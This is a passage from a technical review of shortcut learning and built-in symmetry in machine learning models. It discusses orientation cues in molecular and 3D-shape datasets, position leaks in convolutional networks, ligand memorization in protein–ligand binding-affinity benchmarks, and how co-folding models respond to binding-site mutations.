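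The same test works for other symmetries. Lawrence and colleagues describe a language model that other researchers had trained to write crystal structures as text. A crystal is the same whatever order its atoms are listed in, but shuffling the lists during training made the model's crystals worse. Lawrence and colleagues suspected that the original lists followed a convention, and a classifier could tell shuffled lists from the originals 95 percent of the time. Such a convention is unlikely to fail in use, because the model writes the lists itself.

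### Does orientation predict the label?

A preferred orientation is a cue only if it carries information about the label. To measure this, Lawrence and colleagues use a small, untrained equivariant network to assign each example an orientation that rotates with the example. A second network then predicts the label from that orientation alone. They take the ratio between its error and its error after random rotation. A ratio of 1 means that the orientation did not help the network predict the label.

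The ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for the three reported QM9 properties, and 1.03 for the dipole moments in QM7b, which are vectors that describe how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule. It was 1.41 for ModelNet40, where the comparison uses accuracy.

Lippmann and colleagues found a somewhat stronger signal in QM9. They trained a network on only the directions of each molecule's main axes. Compared with always guessing the average, its squared error was 23 percent lower for vibrational energy and 15 percent lower for heat capacity. The heat capacity result is a drop of about 8 percent in the typical error, close to the 5 percent that Lawrence and colleagues found. In both studies, orientation was a much weaker cue than in the laboratory's files.

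A network that takes the whole molecule as input may not use such a weak cue. Lippmann and colleagues trained a direction-sensitive transformer on aligned molecules, then tested it on aligned and randomly rotated ones. For vibrational energy in QM9, rotation raised the average error only from 0.0049 to 0.0051 electronvolts. But for the repulsion between atomic nuclei in QMugs, a set of larger, drug-like molecules, the error rose from 107 to 151 hartrees.

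Lippmann and colleagues conclude that these networks rely strongly on alignment. That seems overstated for QM9, where the error rose by 4 percent. The increase in QMugs is large, but much of it may come from unfamiliar orientations. When the network was trained on randomly oriented QMugs molecules, its error on aligned test molecules was only 86 hartrees, so training on aligned molecules had not helped even when the test molecules were aligned too. A rotation-invariant version of the network had the lowest error, 64 hartrees.

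### Useful information or a shortcut

Removing orientation has opposite effects on ModelNet40 and QM7b. The table shows Lawrence and colleagues' results on the original and randomly rotated test examples. Dipole errors are in thousandths of an atomic unit.

| Training | ModelNet40 accuracy (%), original → rotated | QM7b dipole error, original → rotated |
|---|---|---|
| No rotated copies | 78.1 → 16.9 | 100 → 161 |
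| Rotated copies | 62.0 → 62.4 | 52 → 53 |
| Built-in equivariance | 60.1 → 60.1 | 41 → 41 |

On ModelNet40, training with rotated copies lowers the score by 16 points if test objects are upright and raises it by 45 if they are randomly oriented. If a fraction $p$ of the objects are randomly oriented, the network trained without rotated copies scores about $78.1 - 61.2p$, while the one trained with them scores about 62 whatever $p$ is. Training with rotated copies is therefore better once $p$ exceeds about 26 percent. The fraction would probably be lower than that in a furniture catalog and higher for a robot clearing rubble.

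Orientation is therefore useful information in the catalog but a possible shortcut in the rubble, even if the network and its training data are the same. This is why Lawrence and colleagues say that it takes knowledge of the field to decide whether failure on rotated examples is a problem.

Their measure probably understates what orientation contributes on ModelNet40, because it tests orientation alone. A flat panel could be a table top or a door, and knowing which way is up helps only in combination with the shape. This may be why orientation predicts the class so poorly by itself, even though removing it lowers accuracy by 16 points.

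On QM7b, the equivariant model has less than half the error of the ordinary one, even on the original, aligned molecules. The alignment contains almost no information about the dipole, so the model loses little by ignoring it. Results for QM9 were mostly similar. Training with rotated copies improved some predictions on the original test molecules and made little difference to most others.

Lawrence and colleagues then deliberately made orientation informative by rotating each QM7b molecule so that its dipole pointed along the z axis. An ordinary network now had to predict only the dipole's magnitude, and its error fell from 100 to 37, below the equivariant model's error, which stayed at 41.

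Nobody could use that advantage on new molecules, because turning a molecule this way requires already knowing its dipole. If a network always predicted a dipole of the right length along z, its average error per coordinate on randomly oriented molecules would be two-thirds of that length, compared with half for predicting no dipole at all. A laboratory could, however, reproduce CORINA's alignment on new molecules by running them through the same program, without knowing their properties. The alignment would still disappear if the laboratory used the model in a simulation where molecules tumble freely.

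Lawrence and colleagues also prove that alignment has no effect on how an equivariant network trains. If rotating an example and its label together leaves the loss unchanged, every rotated copy gives the same gradient. So two training runs that start from the same weights end with the same weights, even if every molecule is rotated differently in one of them. This supports the earlier assumption that a built-in symmetry acts like perfect randomization of the cues it moves.

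The proof fails if the loss depends on direction. Lippmann and colleagues point to datasets that store a molecule's electron density on a rectangular grid. Rotating the molecule changes which points enter the loss, so alignment could influence even an equivariant model.

### Why equivariance helps on aligned molecules

Equivariance can help even when the test molecules have the same alignment as the training molecules. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that this is because a chemical group can point in many directions within aligned molecules. An equivariant network that learns the group in one direction recognizes it in all of them.

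To test the idea, Lawrence and colleagues cut QM9 molecules into fragments, each consisting of an atom and its bonded neighbors. The classifier's score fell from 98.3 percent for whole molecules to 65.9 percent for fragments. On ModelNet40, it fell from 96.6 percent for whole shapes to 55.6 percent for patches of 10 points. In both datasets, small pieces occur in more varied orientations than whole objects, yet equivariance lowered accuracy on ModelNet40. The explanation is therefore incomplete without the fact that orientation is more informative in ModelNet40. Lawrence and colleagues say they have not established a causal link.

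### When an invariant answer still benefits from orientation

Removing orientation can raise the error even when the right answer does not depend on orientation. Lawrence and colleagues prove this for linear regression, where training on all rotated copies of the data gives the same model as building in the invariance.

They first consider $n$ examples and a smaller number of features $d$, of which $d_0$ are invariant. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected errors beyond the noise itself are

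$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\ \text{(ordinary)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma^2 d_0}{n-d_0-1}\ \text{(invariance built in)}.$$

The second is always smaller, even if the data favor some orientations. Averaging a model after training is riskier, because Elesedy and Zaidi's guarantee does not cover such data.

Suppose there are 24 examples with three inputs whose order shouldn't matter. The only invariant feature is the sum of the inputs. Two other features describe differences between the inputs and should get no weight. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.65 with the sum and none with the other. Building in the invariance reduces the expected error from $0.15\sigma^2$ to $0.045\sigma^2$, but averaging the ordinary model over all orderings of the inputs after fitting raises it to $0.32\sigma^2$.

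Averaging hurts here because the ordinary model can hardly distinguish the sum from the differences. If it puts too much weight on one, it tends to put too little on the others, and these mistakes largely cancel. Averaging removes the weights on the differences, so nothing offsets the mistake in the weight on the sum. As the correlations approach 0.71, the error after averaging grows without limit.

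Building in the invariance can also increase error when there are more features than examples. Lawrence and colleagues study data with a few strong patterns, each an equal mixture of an invariant and a non-invariant feature, while everything else varies very little. The invariant model has the higher expected error when there are more examples than strong patterns but fewer examples than invariant features.

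Their simulation used 100 examples, 500 features (200 of them invariant) and 50 strong patterns. In the limit where the patterns dominate completely, their formulas give an expected error of $1.25\sigma^2$ for the ordinary model and $2\sigma^2$ for the invariant one. Both models fit the training labels exactly, including the noise. The ordinary model can spread that noise over 450 weak directions, where it adds little error, but the invariant model has only 150 such directions.

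The ordinary model's advantage depends on the patterns continuing to hold. In this example, the formulas imply that if only one invariant feature of a pattern matters, the ordinary model gives that feature on average 0.56 of the weight it should have and gives 0.44 to its non-invariant partner. If the two features become unrelated where people use the model, but vary as much as before, the misplaced weight adds a squared error equal to about 40 percent of the variance that the invariant feature explains. The invariant model avoids this error because it puts no weight on the partner.

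### Position leaks in image networks

Convolutional networks can detect an object's position from the edges of the image, as the earlier experiment with corner patches showed.

The leak also occurs in networks that were not trained to report position. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of networks trained to classify photographs, then trained one small extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the networks' internal activations. The predictions had a correlation with the true position of 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. When the layer had only the image to work from, the correlation was 0.01. On completely black images, the correlation for ResNet-152 was 0.99, so the information could not have come from the content of photographs.

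Researchers have traced much of the position information in convolutional networks to zero padding, the border of zeros that most of them add around an image. Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation between predicted and true position to 0.38. Position also survives the final step of many networks, which averages each channel (a map of where one feature occurs) over the whole image and so should erase it. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains that the network encodes position in which channels are active.

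Even if position can be read from a network, the network may not rely on it. Kayhan and van Gemert tested for reliance with pictures of a red block and a green block, labeled by which block was on the left. In training, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. The table shows accuracy in percent when the test pictures kept that arrangement and when they reversed it.

| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Reversed |
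|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Standard zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Picture wraps around at the edges | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Enough zeros for the whole filter to cover every pixel | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The first two networks relied almost entirely on height. The other two could not use it, so they learned the order of the colors instead and were less accurate on the original arrangement. Wrapping did worse than extra zeros because it brings content from one side of the picture to the other.

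The network without padding relied on position most. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict this, since it reports that a lack of padding prevents networks from encoding position. The two experiments probably measure different things. Without padding, a blank image produces the same activations everywhere, so the activations don't indicate position. But an object near an edge can still produce a different response from the same object elsewhere, as the corner patches did.

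Removing position discards useful information when position helps distinguish the classes. Kayhan and van Gemert note that photographers tend to put the sky at the top of a picture and sofas at the bottom, and that a network should use location if it distinguishes the classes. They found that removing location helped mainly when data were scarce. It raised accuracy from 26.4 to 31.1 percent with 50 training images per ImageNet class, but made little difference with large amounts of data.

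### Symmetries that the task does not have

A built-in symmetry can also remove part of the core feature, as in the example of the 6s and 9s, but in practice digit classifiers lose less accuracy than that example suggests. Lawrence and colleagues averaged a digit classifier over all four quarter turns during training, and it still scored 98.0 percent on MNIST, compared with 98.8 percent for the ordinary network. If it could not tell 6s from 9s, it would have lost about 10 points, since these make up roughly a fifth of the digits. Handwritten 6s and 9s must therefore differ in more than orientation.

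An exact symmetry can also be too strict when an outcome is less symmetric than its starting conditions. Lippmann and colleagues mention polar fluids, in which molecules can settle into a shared direction that nothing in advance singled out. If a rotation $g$ leaves the input unchanged, so that $gx = x$, an equivariant model must satisfy

$$f(x) = f(gx) = g\,f(x).$$

If the input looks the same from every side, rotating it changes nothing, so the model's output must also stay the same under rotation. The only arrow the model can then predict has length zero, although the real flow does have a direction.

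Mirror images are a more serious problem for the laboratory. Many molecules are *chiral*, which means that no rotation turns them into their mirror image, just as no rotation turns a left hand into a right hand. Both forms have the same distances between their atoms, so a model that receives only those distances cannot tell them apart. A developer who uses distances to make the model ignore rotation also makes it ignore reflection.

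A reflection-invariant model makes the same prediction for a molecule and its mirror image. This does no harm when predicting a molecule's energy, which is the same for both forms in isolation. But it can cause errors when predicting whether a molecule blocks an enzyme. Enzymes are chiral, so one form may fit where its mirror image does not. If only one form blocks the enzyme, the model must get one of the two wrong.

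The lost information can also make the model rely more on a shortcut. In the laboratory's files A, chemistry agrees with the label 90 percent of the time and size 80 percent, so chemistry outweighs size once rotation invariance has removed orientation. Now suppose that handedness decides the label for a fraction $h$ of the molecules, and that the model's view of their chemistry is no better than chance without it. Chemistry then agrees with the label only

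$$0.9(1-h) + 0.5h = 0.9 - 0.4h$$

of the time. If $h$ is more than 25 percent, this falls below 80 percent, and size decides every answer. The correct rotation symmetry had made the model ignore size, and the unintended reflection symmetry makes it depend on size completely.

The laboratory can avoid this without giving up rotation invariance. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the arrows from one atom to three others. Then $a\cdot(b\times c)$ is the signed volume of the box they span. Rotation leaves this volume unchanged, and reflection reverses its sign. A model that receives such volumes along with the distances can therefore distinguish left-handed molecules from right-handed ones, but still cannot use orientation.

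## Evidence from drug-binding and protein-structure models

The laboratory's question, whether a molecule blocks an enzyme, is a simplified version of a standard task in drug discovery. Chemists call a small molecule that binds to a protein a *ligand*, and they want to predict how strongly it binds or where on the protein it sits. Many models for this task are exactly invariant to rotation, but they can still take a well-documented shortcut by basing their predictions on how strongly similar ligands bound in the training data.

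Researchers usually express binding strength, or *affinity*, as $-\log_{10}K$, where $K$ is roughly the ligand concentration at which half of the protein molecules have a ligand attached. An increase of one unit means that this happens at a tenth of the concentration. The core feature is the fit between ligand and protein, but the ligand alone is often a useful cue. Suppose a company designs a drug for one enzyme, and a database contains the drug only paired with that enzyme and its close relatives, so every entry for the drug shows strong binding. A model that always predicts strong binding for this drug will be right about another relative of the enzyme and probably wrong about an unrelated protein.

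Rotating the complex (the protein together with its ligand) cannot expose this shortcut. Let $L(x)$ be the ligand in complex $x$, and let $h$ be a rule that looks up the affinities of similar ligands. A rotation $g$ moves the atoms but leaves the ligand the same molecule, so

$$h(L(gx)) = h(L(x)).$$

The rule is itself invariant, so building in the symmetry does not remove it.

### Good scores without the protein

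Most affinity models train on PDBbind, a collection of protein–ligand structures with measured affinities. Its 2020 version contains 19,443 complexes. The standard test set, CASF-2016, consists of 285 complexes that its developers selected from PDBbind. According to Volkov's doctoral thesis (2023), they grouped the higher-quality complexes by protein, discarded groups with fewer than six members, and selected five complexes from each of 57 groups. For each test complex, this leaves at least one complex with the same or a very similar protein for training.

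*The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* (Libouban, Aci-Sèche and colleagues, 2023) reports that all the proteins in this test set and about a third of its ligands also occur in the training data, though never in the same combination. A model can therefore score well by memorizing either the protein or the ligand.

Volkov, Turk and colleagues (2022), in *On the Frustration to Predict Binding Affinities from Protein-Ligand Structures*, found signs of shortcut learning in graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and pass information along the connections between them. The networks predicted binding affinity no better when given an explicit description of the contacts between protein and ligand than when given a description of the ligand or the protein alone. Simple rules that copied the affinity of the most similar ligand or protein in the training data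 did well.

Libouban and colleagues trained networks on complexes with either the protein or the ligand deleted and recorded how much the correlation between predicted and measured affinity fell. For the network OctSurf, the published correlation was 0.79 with the whole complex, 0.73 with only the ligand and 0.65 with only the protein. Deleting the protein lowered the correlation by 0.12 for another network, Pafnucy, but by only 0.03 for GraphBAR.

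Pafnucy and GraphBAR handle rotation differently. Pafnucy places the complex on a three-dimensional grid and applies convolutions to it (Stepniewska-Dziubinska, Zielenkiewicz and Siedlecki, 2018, *Development and evaluation of a deep learning model*). Such networks need rotated training copies to deal with rotation. GraphBAR is a graph network and probably ignores orientation. It also seems to get more from the ligand alone than Pafnucy does, as one would expect if blocking orientation made models rely more on other cues. But the two networks differ in much besides symmetry, and Libouban and colleagues did not train either one both with and without rotational invariance.

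A ligand-only network shows how well a model can do with the ligand alone, but not what the full network relies on, since the full network might reach a similar score in a different way. Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023), in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, examined trained networks more directly. For six kinds of graph network, they estimated which connections between atoms mattered most for each prediction. They found that ligand memorization strongly influenced the predictions, but protein memorization did not.

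On average, 45 to 70 percent of the 25 most influential connections were within the ligand, depending on the network, and 21 to 44 percent were between ligand and protein. In one network, the share between ligand and protein rose from 34 percent for weak binders to 52 percent for strong ones, so that network seemed to use the interaction. The percentages are uncertain. When Mastropietro and colleagues ranked connections with a second method, the ligand's share for strong binders in one network was 36 percent, compared with 71 percent under the first method.

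### What happens when similar complexes are removed

Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, measured the overlap between PDBbind and CASF in more detail. They compared complexes by protein shape, ligand chemistry, the ligand's position in the protein, and affinity. They found nearly 600 very similar pairs of training and test complexes, which included 49 percent of the test complexes.

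They then wrote a simple lookup program. For each test complex, it finds the five training complexes with the most similar ligands and averages their affinities. The program ignores the protein, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.707 with the measured affinities in CASF-2016.

To remove the overlap, Graber and colleagues created CleanSplit, a filtered version of PDBbind. They deleted 711 training complexes that resembled a test complex. They also deleted 1,451 that resembled other training complexes, because nearly half of the training data belonged to clusters of similar complexes. With CleanSplit, the lookup program's correlation fell to 0.625.

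Part of that fall comes from how the filter works. It deletes a training complex with the same ligand as a test complex only if the two affinities differ by no more than one unit, so it removes matches that would have given the lookup program a roughly correct answer and can keep matches that give it a wrong one. Even so, 0.625 is a high score for a program that uses no information about the protein. Some of that score may be legitimate, since certain kinds of molecule bind more strongly than others to many proteins.

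Graber and colleagues also retrained two published models, Pafnucy and GenScore, and built their own, GEMS. The table gives the root-mean-square error on CASF-2016, in units of affinity.

| Method | Invariant to rotation | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most similar ligands | Yes | 1.54 | 1.71 |
| Pafnucy | No | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS, protein deleted | Yes | 1.42 | 1.57 |
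| GEMS | Yes | 1.22 | 1.31 |

GenScore's error rose to 1.36 on CleanSplit, a much smaller relative increase than Pafnucy's. It scores distances between ligand atoms and parts of the protein, so it is probably invariant too, although Graber and colleagues do not say so.

Pafnucy's error rose by 42 percent and GEMS's by 7 percent. Symmetry may not explain the difference, because GEMS also did much worse on CleanSplit at first. Graber and colleagues then changed its architecture and added features from language models trained on proteins and molecules. They did not redesign Pafnucy or GenScore.

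The rows for GEMS show more clearly that rotation invariance can leave shortcuts in place. GEMS is exactly invariant to rotation, but with all protein information deleted, the version trained on PDBbind still had a lower error than the lookup program and several published models.

A comparison within GEMS also shows that the shortcut does harm. Of the 285 test complexes, 144 had no close match in PDBbind even before filtering. Graber and colleagues report the error on those 144 and on the full set, so the error on the other 141 can be calculated.

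| GEMS trained on | 141 complexes with a close match | 144 complexes without one |
|---|---|---|
| PDBbind | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| CleanSplit | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Training on CleanSplit improved predictions for the 144 complexes despite using about 12 percent less data. This suggests that the redundant complexes had led GEMS to memorize. The symmetry was the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from changing the data.

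Deleting the protein raises GEMS's error on CleanSplit from 1.31 to 1.57, which shows that GEMS uses the protein. Graber and colleagues conclude from this that its predictions rest on a genuine understanding of protein–ligand interactions, but the evidence doesn't establish that. GEMS could partly be recognizing which protein it is given, because CleanSplit still allows the same protein in training and test data as long as the ligand, its position or the affinity is different enough.

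### Guessing the chemist

Ligands may predict affinity for a reason that has little to do with physics. Chemists tend to work on a few proteins for years and build molecules in a recognizable style. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, tested whether a model could exploit this. They selected 1,815 prolific authors from ChEMBL, a large database of published measurements of how molecules affect proteins.

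They first trained a classifier to guess a molecule's author from its *fingerprint*, a list of the chemical groups it contains. The top guess was one of the paper's authors 27 percent of the time, and the top five guesses included one 60 percent of the time. The test molecules had different structural frameworks from the training molecules, so the classifier was not just recognizing near-copies.

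They then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule was active against a protein, using only the protein's name and the 1,815 author probabilities. The table compares it with models that received other information about the molecule. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information about the molecule | Score |
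|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 |
| Author probabilities | 0.652 |
| Fingerprint | 0.656 |
| Fingerprint and author probabilities | 0.658 |

The last three rows differ by far less than the variation between data splits, which was about 0.065. Molecular weight was barely better than guessing, so size is a weak cue here, whereas it was the shortcut in the laboratory's invented files.

The experiment shows that good results on this benchmark are not enough to tell whether a model has learned chemistry or has learned who works on what. It does not prove that the fingerprint model relies on authorship, because the author probabilities come from the fingerprint and retain much of its information. When Blevins and Quigley tried to reconstruct individual parts of the fingerprint from the author probabilities, the median score was about 0.9. The second model could therefore have learned some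 real chemistry from a compressed description of each molecule.

Testing on molecules from authors absent from the training data would help separate the two. Blevins and Quigley recommend such a test but do not report one. Author names could also give IRM more useful environments than the structural frameworks on which it did worse than ordinary training.

Rotation symmetry cannot remove the authorship cue, because a molecular fingerprint contains no coordinates. A broader invariance to a laboratory's style would risk removing part of the core feature as well, since the laboratory may prefer a certain chemical group because it binds well.

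### Building in the physics of binding

Rotation symmetry is only one of the physical facts that a developer can build in. Kaminow, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models*, tested another, the definition of binding energy:

$$\Delta G = G_{\text{complex}} - (G_{\text{protein}} + G_{\text{ligand}}).$$

Their model passes the complex, the protein alone and the ligand alone through the same network. The Delta version predicts an energy for each, then subtracts the protein and ligand energies from that of the complex. The Concat version joins the three internal representations and learns how to combine them. A baseline uses only the complex.

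Kaminow and colleagues trained these models on a version of PDBbind that keeps similar proteins and ligands out of the test set. Delta generally had the lowest error and the baseline had the highest. The exception was that Concat did better than Delta for one of the two architectures when it was trained on fewer than about 500 complexes.

One of the two architectures used only invariant internal features, such as distances, while the other also used equivariant ones, such as vectors. With subtraction, the two performed about equally well, so the additional directional information brought little benefit for the extra computation. Both architectures predicted an invariant affinity, so the experiment compares two ways of building in the symmetry and does not test whether having it helps.

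Both architectures also respect reflection symmetry, but this does less harm here than in the earlier example of a molecule and its mirror image, because the input also includes the protein, which is chiral. Replacing a ligand with its mirror image while keeping the protein the same changes the distances between ligand and protein atoms, so the model can in principle tell the two ligands apart.

Subtraction may help because it cancels some simple shortcuts. Suppose the network adds a fixed amount $c$ for every atom, whatever surrounds it. If the protein has $n_P$ atoms and the ligand has $n_L$, these amounts contribute

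$$c(n_P+n_L) - (c\,n_P + c\,n_L) = 0$$

to the predicted binding energy. A model with Concat has to learn this cancellation from the data.

But subtraction does not rule out an answer based only on the ligand. Let $h(L)$ be any such answer, for example one from a lookup table. Suppose the network gives an energy of zero whenever a protein is present and $-h(L)$ when it receives the ligand alone. Then

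$$\Delta G = 0 - (0 - h(L)) = h(L).$$

The network can easily tell a protein from a small molecule because a protein has many more atoms. The formula is satisfied exactly, and the protein has no effect on the answer.

A stricter design would add up only contributions from pairs of nearby protein and ligand atoms, so the predicted energy would be zero for a ligand far from the protein. Volkov and colleagues similarly suggested describing only the interactions between the two molecules. Even this design would not remove every ligand shortcut. The sum would still contain information about ligand size, because a larger ligand usually touches more protein atoms.

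Kaminow and colleagues also tested their models on data from real drug projects. One was COVID Moonshot, an open project that measured how strongly more than 1,000 molecules inhibit a protein of the COVID-19 virus. Kaminow's team trained the models on older molecules and tested them on the newest. With enough training data, the structure-based models and two ligand-only models all had an average error of about half a unit. This is expected with a single protein, because the protein's structure cannot explain why one ligand binds better than another unless the model also uses how each ligand fits.

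After training on PDBbind, both structure-based models had lower errors than the ligand-only model on a Zika virus protein that was new to the models, whatever the amount of training data. A ligand-only model is at a disadvantage when it learns from PDBbind, where similar ligands often have very different affinities because they bind to different proteins.

The advantage disappeared when the models were trained on COVID Moonshot instead. All three then did about equally well on the Zika protein, and better than after training on the much larger PDBbind. Kaminow and colleagues attribute much of this to the type of measurement. Almost half of the Zika measurements show only that the affinity lies beyond the range the test could detect. COVID Moonshot contains many such measurements and PDBbind contains none. On the Zika molecules with exact measurements, the gap between structure-based and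 ligand-only models was much smaller.

The Zika result therefore modestly supports using structure and physical constraints. It does not show which constraint was responsible, because all the structure-based models in that test were rotation-invariant and used subtraction, and they also had information about the protein that the ligand-only model lacked.

### Changing the binding site

Other models, called *co-folding* models, predict where the ligand sits. These models, such as AlphaFold 3 from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, take a protein's amino acid sequence and a ligand's chemical structure and predict the position of every atom in both. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether these positions depend on the chemistry of the binding site.

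They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help to hold it in place. Masters and colleagues identified the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP and replaced all of them in three ways:

- **Glycine**, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that held the ligand.
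- **Phenylalanine**, which is bulky and repels water, and fills the site.
- **A dissimilar amino acid**, chosen for its difference from the original in size and polarity.

They gave each altered sequence to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also simulated the atoms' movement to estimate how often ATP would stay bound. The table compares the simulations with the predictions.

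| Binding site | ATP bound in simulation (%) | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61 | All find the right position, at least roughly |
| Glycine | 42 | All keep ATP in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0 | RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 keep ATP fully inside the site; the others shift it but stay near |
| Dissimilar | 0 | All keep ATP in the original site |

The simulations make the glycine test weaker evidence against the models than it first appears. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone, and nothing blocks its way into the site, so predicting that it stays there is often reasonable. The other two tests are more convincing. Several of the predicted structures contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

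All four models had CDK2 with ATP in their training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a MEK1 complex that none of the models had trained on. Three models again placed the ligand in nearly the same position after every change to the protein. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, had failed to place it correctly even in the original protein.

To see how general the problem is, they applied the three changes to all 285 complexes in CASF-2016 and ran AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its original position in 78 percent of cases without mutations and in 42 to 52 percent with them. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and neighboring atoms in a molecule are typically one or two ångströms apart.) The mutations changed many predictions, but a large share of the high-confidence ones still placed the ligand in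 a site that no longer suited it.

These figures probably overstate memorization of individual complexes. Co-folding models also receive an *alignment*, a set of related sequences from other organisms, and structures of similar proteins. Masters and colleagues point out that the search for these sequences and structures may return the same results after a few mutations. The model then receives mostly unchanged information and returns a mostly unchanged structure. Masters and colleagues also found no correlation between a complex's sensitivity to mutation and the number of similar examples in the training data.

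The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which weakens its binding to a protein that normally holds it. In simulations, glucose stayed bound 91 percent of the time without methyl groups, 81 percent with one and 6 percent with two. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the ligand out of the binding site as methyl groups were added, and Boltz-1 responded more slowly. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues consider this a strength, but in their simulations the ligand mostly stayed bound with one methyl group.

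### Does built-in symmetry make a difference here?

RoseTTAFold All-Atom has rotation symmetry built in, because it updates atom positions with an equivariant network. AlphaFold 3 starts from random positions and removes noise step by step. Its network has no built-in rotation symmetry and was trained on randomly rotated structures instead. Chai-1 and Boltz-1 largely follow AlphaFold 3's design. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, also rotates and shifts the atoms at random before each denoising step (Hasyim, 2026, *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*).

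RoseTTAFold All-Atom kept ATP in the altered sites at least as persistently as AlphaFold 3 did, so an equivariant network does not prevent the problem. This does not show that equivariance makes the problem worse, because the two models also differ in training data, size and how they generate structures. Chai-1, like AlphaFold 3, has no built-in rotation symmetry, yet it behaved like RoseTTAFold All-Atom both when phenylalanine filled the site and when Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative charges with positive ones. The models without the symmetry therefore differ from one another about as much as they differ from the one that has it.

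There is also reason to expect rotation symmetry to matter little, because rotation does not change the input sequence or the ligand's chemical structure. If a model has learned that sequences resembling CDK2 hold ATP in a certain place, it can apply that rule without violating the symmetry.

A comparison of AlphaFold 3 with ESMFold suggests the opposite. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered the sequences of 200 proteins and compared the new predictions with the originals. They chose substitutions that should disrupt the protein, such as a large polar amino acid in place of a small water-repelling one. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold after 40 percent of the amino acids had changed. ESMFold, a Meta model that works from a single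 sequence, was much more sensitive, and its predictions changed sharply as the share of altered amino acids rose from 20 to 40 percent.

ESMFold builds its structures with an equivariant module, so the model with built-in symmetry responds more to mutations in this comparison, but not in Masters and colleagues' tests. The more likely explanation for ESMFold's sensitivity is that it uses no alignment. Its only input is the mutated sequence, while AlphaFold 3 also receives related sequences that may stay largely the same. A fair test of symmetry would compare two versions of one model, with the same data and alignments, where only one version is equivariant.

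### Memorized structures and learned physics

Feldman and colleagues' result shows an unwanted invariance that nobody built in. A protein's structure depends on its sequence, so a model that gives the same structure for very different sequences may not be using part of the core feature. Such a model resembles the image networks whose internal activations stayed the same when researchers changed what the image showed.

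How serious this is depends on what the altered proteins would do, and Feldman and colleagues did not make them in a laboratory. Many would probably not fold at all. AlphaFold 3 always outputs a structure, and nearly all of its training examples are stable, natural proteins. Its confidence score is the only indication that a structure may be unreliable, and the average score fell slowly, from 0.73 with 5 percent of the sequence changed to 0.62 with 20 percent. Even the lower average is above 0.6, which researchers commonly treat as the threshold for high confidence.

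They also tested 15 proteins that can switch between two folds, placing the mutations in regions known to affect the switch. Below the 40 percent level, the average similarity to the original prediction was 0.63, on a scale where 1 means identical and anything above 0.5 counts as the same fold. The predictions were therefore less stable than strict invariance would require. The result also doesn't show that AlphaFold 3 missed a real switch in every case, since not every mutation in these regions causes one.

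The evidence on memorization is mixed. AlphaFold 3 was equally insensitive for proteins with and without similar sequences in its training data, so sequence memorization alone cannot explain the insensitivity. But for single-chain proteins, its confidence had a correlation of 0.39 with the protein's structural similarity to its best match in the older data, and only 0.03 with sequence similarity. Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 relies on memorized structural templates. Common folds may also be easier to predict, which would produce the same correlation.

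Hasyim looked for learned physics in a different way, by studying the whole range of shapes that Boltz-2 can generate for the same input. Real proteins move between shapes, and physics determines how common each one is. Let $s$ be a measurement that distinguishes the shapes, such as the distance from a known crystal structure, and let $p(s)$ be the probability that the model generates a shape with that value. Hasyim defines the model's landscape as

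$$F(s) = -\ln p(s),$$

so common shapes correspond to valleys and rare ones to hills. A shape that appears once in 10,000 attempts would take about 10,000 attempts to see once, which makes the hills hard to map.

Hasyim's method starts from a structure that the model has generated, slightly changes the random numbers behind it, and generates a new one. It accepts the change from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

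$$\min\{1,\; e^{V(s)-V(s')}\},$$

where $V$ is a penalty that grows for shapes the search has already visited often. This pushes the search toward rare shapes. Weighting each structure by $e^{V(s)}$ afterwards recovers the model's original probabilities. In a simple test with two valleys, the method spent 8.1 percent of its samples on the hill between them, compared with 0.1 percent without the penalty.

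The method found physically reasonable changes of shape when applied to Boltz-2. In EF-Tu, a bacterial protein whose parts swing open and shut, the movements in the model followed the differences between crystal structures. Of the shapes it found there, only a half-open one was far from the training data. The model too strongly favored crystal-like shapes close to its training data, and Hasyim concludes that it has both learned some physics and memorized training data. That conclusion fits the mutation tests better than physics or memorization alone, because the models often moved a ligand when its chemistry changed enough but tended to leave it near a familiar binding site.

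## Evidence from models of forces, materials and particle physics

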